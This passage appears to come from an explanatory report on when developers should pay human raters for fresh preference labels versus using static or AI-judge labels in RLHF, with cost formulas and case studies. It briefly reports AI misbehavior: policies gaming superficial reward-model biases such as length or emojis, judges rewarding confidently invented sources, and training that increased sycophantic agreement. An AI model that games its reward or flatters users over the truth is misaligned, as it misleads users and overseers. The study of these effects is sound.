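On chat pairs, the method's accuracy against these labels rose from 74.7% to 89.6%, and relabeling the whole dataset raised it to 91.8%. The two higher figures are far above the 63% to 77% agreement of human raters in the projects described earlier, probably because a reward model can predict another reward model's choices more easily than a person's. The original human labels were little more useful than GPT-4o's.

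Xu and colleagues' results on scheduling are more useful for planning rounds. Collecting the human labels in several batches, with a new reward model choosing each batch, improved accuracy by up to 4.2% over collecting them all at once. Very small batches gave no clear further benefit, and they recommend about two batches. Without any human labels, five repetitions raised accuracy on chat pairs only from 75.0% to 75.7%.

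Choosing the most informative examples for people to label doesn't always help. Hakimi and colleagues tried several methods of selecting TikTok comments for labeling, and none reliably beat random selection. Their task was to classify short comments, which may have left less room for improvement than comparing chat responses.

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI also combined human and AI labels. In each of eight cycles, they tested a reward model on human-verified pairs, found its errors and collected similar pairs for AI judges to label. They collected more similar pairs for larger errors, up to eight per error. They showed the judges similar human-verified pairs as examples and took a consensus across several models. A second stage, which needed no people, used the reward models and judges to filter 40 million public pairs down to 26 million.

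The filtering was essential. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs produced a reward model no better than the one Skywork AI had started with. Liu and colleagues had reserved the pairs with original human labels for the first stage, so these 12 million were the kind of cheap data whose benefit Banerjee and colleagues found to level off.

Liu and colleagues then tested how much each kind of filtering raised the starting model's average benchmark score. Filtering by AI judges alone added 0.1 points, which could be noise, while human filtering added 2.3. When the AI judges were shown human-verified examples, the score was 0.9 points higher than with AI filtering without them.

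In a separate test, people who saw only the conversation and two responses added 0.4 points to a score of 71.0. The gain rose to 1.1 points when they also had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 when they could use search engines and AI assistants as well. The 0.4-point gain is doubtful because Liu and colleagues gave each group different pairs, and the pairs alone could shift scores by up to 0.6 points. The 3.2-point gain is more convincing and suggests that a human label is worth much more when the rater has time and tools.

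These scores measure how well reward models do on benchmarks, and the pairs came from public datasets. The project shows how to get more use out of existing comparisons. This is cheaper than collecting a new round, but those comparisons don't include a new policy's responses.

### Objections to AI labels

AI judges have biases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's textbook, treats the judge's choices as a stand-in for people's. The key questions, according to the survey, are how well the two match and how the mismatch affects training. The survey also describes recent work on combining many biased AI labels with a few good human ones to provably recover human preferences.

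Human raters are biased too, and the Google researchers found that policies trained on either human or AI labels wrote longer responses than the baseline. However, the biases of 500 raters partly cancel out, while a single AI judge applies the same biases to every pair. Small changes in a prompt can also change a model's labels considerably. When Hakimi and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 two specific questions about each of 25,974 comments, it labeled 21.8% hostile to immigrants, compared with 30.2% when they asked one general question.

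A judge may also miss the same mistakes as the policy, particularly if both come from the same model family, so a policy that confidently invents a source may get a good score every time. The Google researchers' results partly answer this worry. For helpful dialogue, they used the same model as the starting policy and as the judge that scored answers directly, and human evaluators still preferred the trained policy to the baseline 66% of the time. A model can evidently recognize a better answer more often than it writes one. But these evaluators would also have missed errors that were hard to spot.

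Using a judge from another family is a cheap precaution. It reduces the problem less if both families learned from much the same text.

AI labels also add no new information about what people want. If users start asking for something new, or begin to dislike a habit they once tolerated, the AI judge still labels according to its existing training and instructions. A developer can add a principle in minutes, much faster than running a new round of human labeling, but someone first has to notice the change. The Constitutional AI experiments worked well in part because Anthropic's researchers already knew that evasive answers were a problem. Having people read fresh responses is one way to find problems that no principle covers yet.

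On difficult questions, the accuracy of AI feedback depends heavily on which model is the judge. JudgeBench is a set of hard pairs on which a random choice would be right half the time. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4o chose correctly on 59.8%, while o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, reached 86.2%. But o3-mini got only 67.5% of the knowledge questions right, against 87.5% or more in reasoning, math and coding. Reasoning helps a judge check a calculation but doesn't supply facts it doesn't know. Newer models are probably better at both. Ordinary raters may do no better than such a judge on these questions, so the realistic alternative to AI feedback is a specialist at perhaps $20 per comparison.

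Contested questions are harder because they may have no correct choice. Hakimi and colleagues' raters agreed with one another on over 90% of clear-cut comments but on only 56% to 69% of the most disputed ones. Most of the AI setups labeled too many comments about border control and economic competition as hostile. When a judge gives a pair 60% to 40%, the split reflects the model's uncertainty, which needn't match the share of people on each side.

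Classifiers trained on GPT-5.2 labels did better than classifiers trained on human labels, at roughly a tenth of the cost. The researchers needed people mainly to label the 1,200 comments used to develop and test the classifiers.

### What stays human, and labels from users

Developers have disclosed little about which labels they still buy from people. Anthropic still pays people to choose between responses, but its publications on Claude Opus 5 and Meta's on Llama 4 don't show how many of the preference labels came from people. Meta's character project and Skywork AI published more, and both kept people involved.

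Developers first used AI judges to label preferences, then to evaluate models and later to score responses against written rubrics, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Rubrics let developers train on tasks whose answers a program can't check, without a person or an AI judge comparing pairs of responses.

Users could also replace some paid raters, since they see the current model's responses and react to them for free. But thumbs ratings, which Anthropic may train on, are hard to turn into comparisons. When responses to two different prompts get opposite ratings, the one with the thumbs-down may have had the harder prompt. Votes from strangers can also measure the wrong thing, as happened with the Reddit dataset.

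A product can collect real comparisons by showing users two responses to their own prompt. Suppose it has ten million conversations a day, shows two responses in one of every 1,000, and half of those users choose. That yields 5,000 comparisons a day, more than Anthropic collected from raters in an average week of its 2022 project. If users pick the better response 60% of the time and paid raters do so 75% of the time, then by the earlier information formula, a day's choices carry about as much information as 770 paid labels, and a week's about as much as 5,400.

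But users don't have instructions to check facts, and they may reward an answer for agreeing with them. They also can't compare responses from an unreleased policy, so if a developer retrains several times between releases, only its staff, its raters or an AI judge can label the versions in between. Even Meta's character project, which drew heavily on data from its users, paid raters to compare responses.

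## When a new human round is worth its cost

Whether to pay raters for another round depends on what else the money could buy. The simplest alternative is to buy more labels of the kind the developer already has. A round costs F + cn + dT, where F covers setup, serving the model and checking the labels, c is the price of each of n labels, and d is the cost of each of T days of delay.

Let one fresh label be worth k static ones. If static labels also cost c each and bring no setup or delay, the same money would buy (F + cn + dT) / c of them. The round delivers the equivalent of k × n, so it pays if

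k > 1 + (F + dT) / (cn).

The threshold is always above 1, so a new round is not worth its cost if its labels are no better than the old ones.

We can use the $1.30 price per label and assume that F + dT is $50,000, for example $20,000 for setup, serving and checking plus ten days of delay at $3,000 a day.

| Round | Labels | Cost of labels | Static labels that one fresh label must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
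| Anthropic's average week | 4,400 | $5,720 | 9.7 |
| All of Anthropic's online labels | 22,000 | $28,600 | 2.7 |
| Llama 2's average batch | 101,292 | $131,680 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2's last batch | 249,356 | $324,163 | 1.15 |

Fixed costs add the most per label in small rounds. If a fresh label is worth two static ones, the round needs at least 38,500 labels to pay for itself, and if it is worth 1.5, the round needs 77,000. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier methods of choosing informative comparisons cut the labels needed by a factor of two to five, on a narrower range of prompts than they used. If a fresh label were worth two to five static ones, a round would need between about 9,600 and 38,500 labels to pay for itself.

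Small rounds can still be worth their cost if most of the overhead is a one-time expense. Anthropic already had its raters and interface in place when the weekly rounds began. If each week added only $5,000 of overhead, the threshold for 4,400 labels would fall from 9.7 to 1.9.

### Where the assumptions fail

The value of k, the number of static labels that one fresh label is worth, changes from round to round. It is 1 if the policy hasn't changed since the last labels were collected, and it should rise as the policy changes. It falls if near-ties become more common in the fresh set. Suppose k is 3 when near-ties make up 20% of both sets. If near-ties are worth nothing and grow to half of the fresh set, k falls to 1.9, and a round of 22,000 labels is no longer worth its cost.

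Whether a new round is worth its cost also depends on how many static labels the developer already has, because each additional one helps less. By the formula Anthropic's researchers fitted, adding 22,000 static labels to 96,000 would raise reward-model accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points. The same number of fresh labels would have to raise it by about 0.7 points to reach the threshold of 2.7. That seems modest next to the gains of 12 points or more that Meta's character project saw on each new batch, although freshness probably doesn't account for all of those gains.

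The overhead F is hard to check because neither Anthropic nor Meta has published it. Compute may be only a small part of it for small models. In *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026) estimate that training costs at most $0.0003 per example for models of up to 8 billion parameters, compared with $0.50 to $1.00 for human annotation. Their estimate leaves out engineering and infrastructure, and retraining a much larger policy by reinforcement learning costs far more.

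F also grows with the size of the round if raters have to wait for the model. Keeping 520 raters idle for a week would cost $312,000 by the earlier estimate, and adding that to the $50,000 raises the threshold for Llama 2's last batch from 1.15 to 2.1. Waiting for the raters to finish may cost almost nothing if the team has other useful work to do.

Static labels may also be free, in which case the formula gives no useful threshold, because free labels beat paid ones at any value of k. But the supply of free labels is limited. The public human datasets that Banerjee and colleagues used, excluding the one that made every model worse, contain about 156,000 examples in total, 93,000 of them summaries. A developer that has already trained on all the relevant ones has to choose between a new round and stopping, and decide whether a better model is worth the round's full cost.

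AI labels change the alternative most. If they cost c′ each, and their own overhead is negligible, the threshold becomes

k > (F + cn + dT) / (c′n),

where k is now the number of AI labels that one fresh human label is worth. At Banerjee and colleagues' price of $0.0102 per helpfulness pair, k has to exceed 350 for a round of 22,000 and 147 for a round of 249,356. Those numbers look prohibitive, but they assume that the last AI label is as useful as the first, and in Banerjee and colleagues' experiments the benefit soon levelled off. Once more AI labels add nothing, their low price no longer matters.

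They advise starting with synthetic data and paying for human labels where the higher ceiling justifies the price and the developer has vetted the source. They leave open whether a small amount of targeted human data could raise the ceiling of synthetic data more cheaply.

### Signs that a developer can watch

A developer can check for some signs that its old labels are no longer useful at no cost, and for most of the others by running a small pilot with raters.

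The developer can test the reward model's accuracy on new outputs by having two raters judge each of 500 pairs from the latest policy. The 1,000 judgments cost $1,300 at $1.30 each. The developer then compares how often the reward model matches a rater with how often the two raters match each other. A reward model that always predicted the majority view would match a single rater at least as often as two raters match each other. So if the raters agree on 72% of pairs and the reward model matches them on 60%, it has at least 12 points left to gain. With 500 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about four points, so a three-point gap could easily be due to chance.

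If raters in the pilot also record how strong each preference is, the developer learns what share of pairs they can barely tell apart. A high share suggests that a full round on the same prompts would be poor value. Using harder prompts or having raters edit the better response would probably help more.

One sign that a new human round is worth its cost is that reward scores rise while human preference does not, though some gap is normal. Before the launch of Meta's character model, reward models predicted that each new version would beat its predecessor in 53.6% to 57.6% of comparisons, according to *CharacterFlywheel*, but human evaluators preferred the new version in only 50.2% to 52.5%. The model still improved, as its win rate against GPT-4o rose from 37.4% to 46.2% between the third and seventh versions. That is about 16 Elo points per version, or a 52.3% win rate over the previous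 one. Distinguishing 52.3% from 50% takes about 1,800 comparisons, so a developer that runs a few hundred could easily overlook the gain from a useful round or pay for one that doesn't help.

**New skills.** Old labels can't teach a reward model to judge something the old policy never did. When Meta's characters began to send images without being asked, someone had to judge whether an image suited that moment in the conversation. Meta had several raters review each case and kept only the cases on which they largely agreed. More static labels can't fill a gap like this, but a targeted batch of new ones may be enough.

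Two kinds of warning sign add no labeling cost. Meta tracks features such as length, emojis and stock phrases in the winning and losing responses, and again in the model's output after each stage of training. A sudden jump in one of them suggests that the policy is exploiting a superficial bias in the reward model. Banerjee and colleagues suggest tracking the share of responses that end mid-sentence. In their synthetic-data runs, whenever the win rate changed by more than a point, this share moved in the opposite direction. They recommend running a full evaluation when the share rises sharply, but don't treat a flat share as proof that further training is safe.

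Together these suggest a rule for deciding when to call raters back:

1. After each training run, check the free alarms and whether users are asking for anything the labels don't cover. If nothing has changed, keep using the labels in hand.
2. If reward scores have run ahead of human preference, first try training the policy less aggressively, as Meta did after its twelfth version.
3. If the problem remains, run the 500-pair pilot. If most pairs are near-ties, change the prompts before buying anything.
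4. If the reward model matches the raters clearly less often than they match each other, have an AI judge label the same pairs. If it matches the raters about as often as they match each other, buy AI labels.
5. Otherwise, estimate k and buy the round if it exceeds the threshold.

To estimate k, the number of static labels that improve the reward model as much as one fresh label, the developer can buy 3,000 fresh labels for about $3,900 and keep 1,000 of them for testing. It then removes 8,000 labels from its static set and trains several reward models on the rest, adding to each either the other 2,000 fresh labels or 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 or 8,000 of the removed ones. If adding 6,000 static labels raises accuracy on the test pairs as much as adding the 2,000 fresh ones, k is about 3. The estimate is based on accuracy on the new policy's outputs, so it may overstate the benefit to the next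 policy. It also comes from a small batch, and k could be lower for later labels in a large batch.

### What developers have decided

Anthropic and Meta both judged repeated rounds of human labeling worth paying for, because they didn't trust a reward model's scores for responses better than the ones it was trained on. Neither company published a comparison of cost and benefit, and both could spread the overhead across several rounds.

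Meta's character project is a more informative case because its users' behavior provided fresh judgments for free. The team trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a thumbs-up or leave written feedback. These signals stayed noisy despite extensive filtering, while the team could control the quality and mix of paid comparisons. It therefore made raters' preferences the main reward. It eventually used only two of the user signals, to help select training examples.

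Open-model projects have more often gone without new human labels, and they cite cost as one reason. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) notes that open recipes rely heavily on strong models such as GPT-4o to produce preference data. It argues that the winning response doesn't have to be good, as long as it is clearly better than the losing one. The researchers tested this by taking an existing synthetic recipe for an 8-billion-parameter model and no longer using any model larger than 3 billion parameters to write or judge responses. Performance fell little, and they present the new recipe as cheaper and more accessible.

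*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its openly documented family of models, adopts this method to improve reasoning, whereas earlier work had mostly used preference tuning to match human values and preferences. Responses that no longer taught the model anything by themselves became useful again when the team paired them with worse ones. This requires a reliable gap in quality between the two responses, and a rater's opinion adds little if the gap is large.

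The saving is considerable. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the 260,000 pairs in the Olmo 3 preference stage it studied:

- 125,000 pair a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and count the larger model's response as the winner.
- 125,000 have labels from a GPT judge.
- 10,000 are multi-turn conversations.

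At $1.30 each, the same number of human comparisons would cost $338,000.

But training on the cheap pairs more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with users at the expense of the truth, and the rate stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. The rate was lower after training on the GPT-judged pairs alone than on the large-against-small pairs alone. A human round wouldn't necessarily have prevented the increase, since raters also reward flattery, but it might have exposed the problem sooner if raters had talked to the new model and researchers had read the conversations.

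Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives a more practical reason. Collecting good human data is so demanding that many new teams use AI feedback or an off-the-shelf reward model instead. Lambert assumes the best preference data comes from the current family of models but acknowledges that the need for such data is "not well documented". In the formula, a team without a working training pipeline has a high F and an uncertain k.

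### Demonstrations or comparisons

A developer with a fixed budget can also buy demonstrations, the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues tested how to split a budget between demonstrations and data for a second training stage, either DPO on comparisons or reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters on math, instruction following, summarization and helpfulness. For each budget, they tried spending 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% on demonstrations.

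Splits between demonstrations and comparisons counted as acceptable if they scored within a chosen margin of the best one. With a 10% margin, acceptable splits covered 55% to 75% of the possible range on most tasks. The acceptable range generally widened with model size, partly because larger models have higher best scores, so a 10% margin allows more slack. It also widened as demonstrations became more expensive than comparisons, up to ten times the price in the main math test.

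Suppose a team has $30,000 and pays $1.30 per comparison and $6.50 per demonstration. If it spends a quarter of the budget on demonstrations and the rest on comparisons, it gets about 1,150 demonstrations and 17,300 comparisons. If it spends three quarters on demonstrations, it gets about 3,460 demonstrations and 5,770 comparisons. Based on Wang and colleagues' results, the two plans could well perform within 10% of each other, so the team could choose the one that is easier to staff.

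To find the range cheaply, they recommend trying the five splits on the smallest model in the same family, at the full budget, and taking the midpoint of the splits whose results are within 5% to 10% of the best. In their runs, this gave an acceptable split for the larger model 94% of the time with a 5% margin and 97% with a 10% margin.

These results may not hold for the large rounds described earlier. Most experiments used 15,000 examples or fewer, the comparisons were static, and the training data closely matched the test. A 10% loss could also cancel the gains of several rounds, if each round improves the model as little as Meta's did before launch. Llama 2's split was far more lopsided, with 27,540 demonstrations and 1.4 million comparisons. Even if a demonstration cost five times as much as a comparison, demonstrations would have made up only about 9% of the labeling cost. That fits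 a broad trend that Wang and colleagues cite from a 2025 study, in which demonstrations help more at small budgets and the relative value of preferences rises as the budget grows.

When a question has a right answer, the developer can pay someone to find it rather than to compare two attempts. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this choice for statistical estimates rather than language-model training. Two AI models guess the answer, and a person can either pick the closer guess or, at a higher price, supply the true answer, which also reveals the closer guess. The paper finds that some true answers are always necessary, because without them the estimate doesn't converge on the right value however much data the developer buys. Comparisons are worth adding only if they provide enough information for their price, relative to true answers. A rater can say which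 of two wrong solutions to a math problem is closer, but the developer may get more for its money from a specialist who solves the problem.
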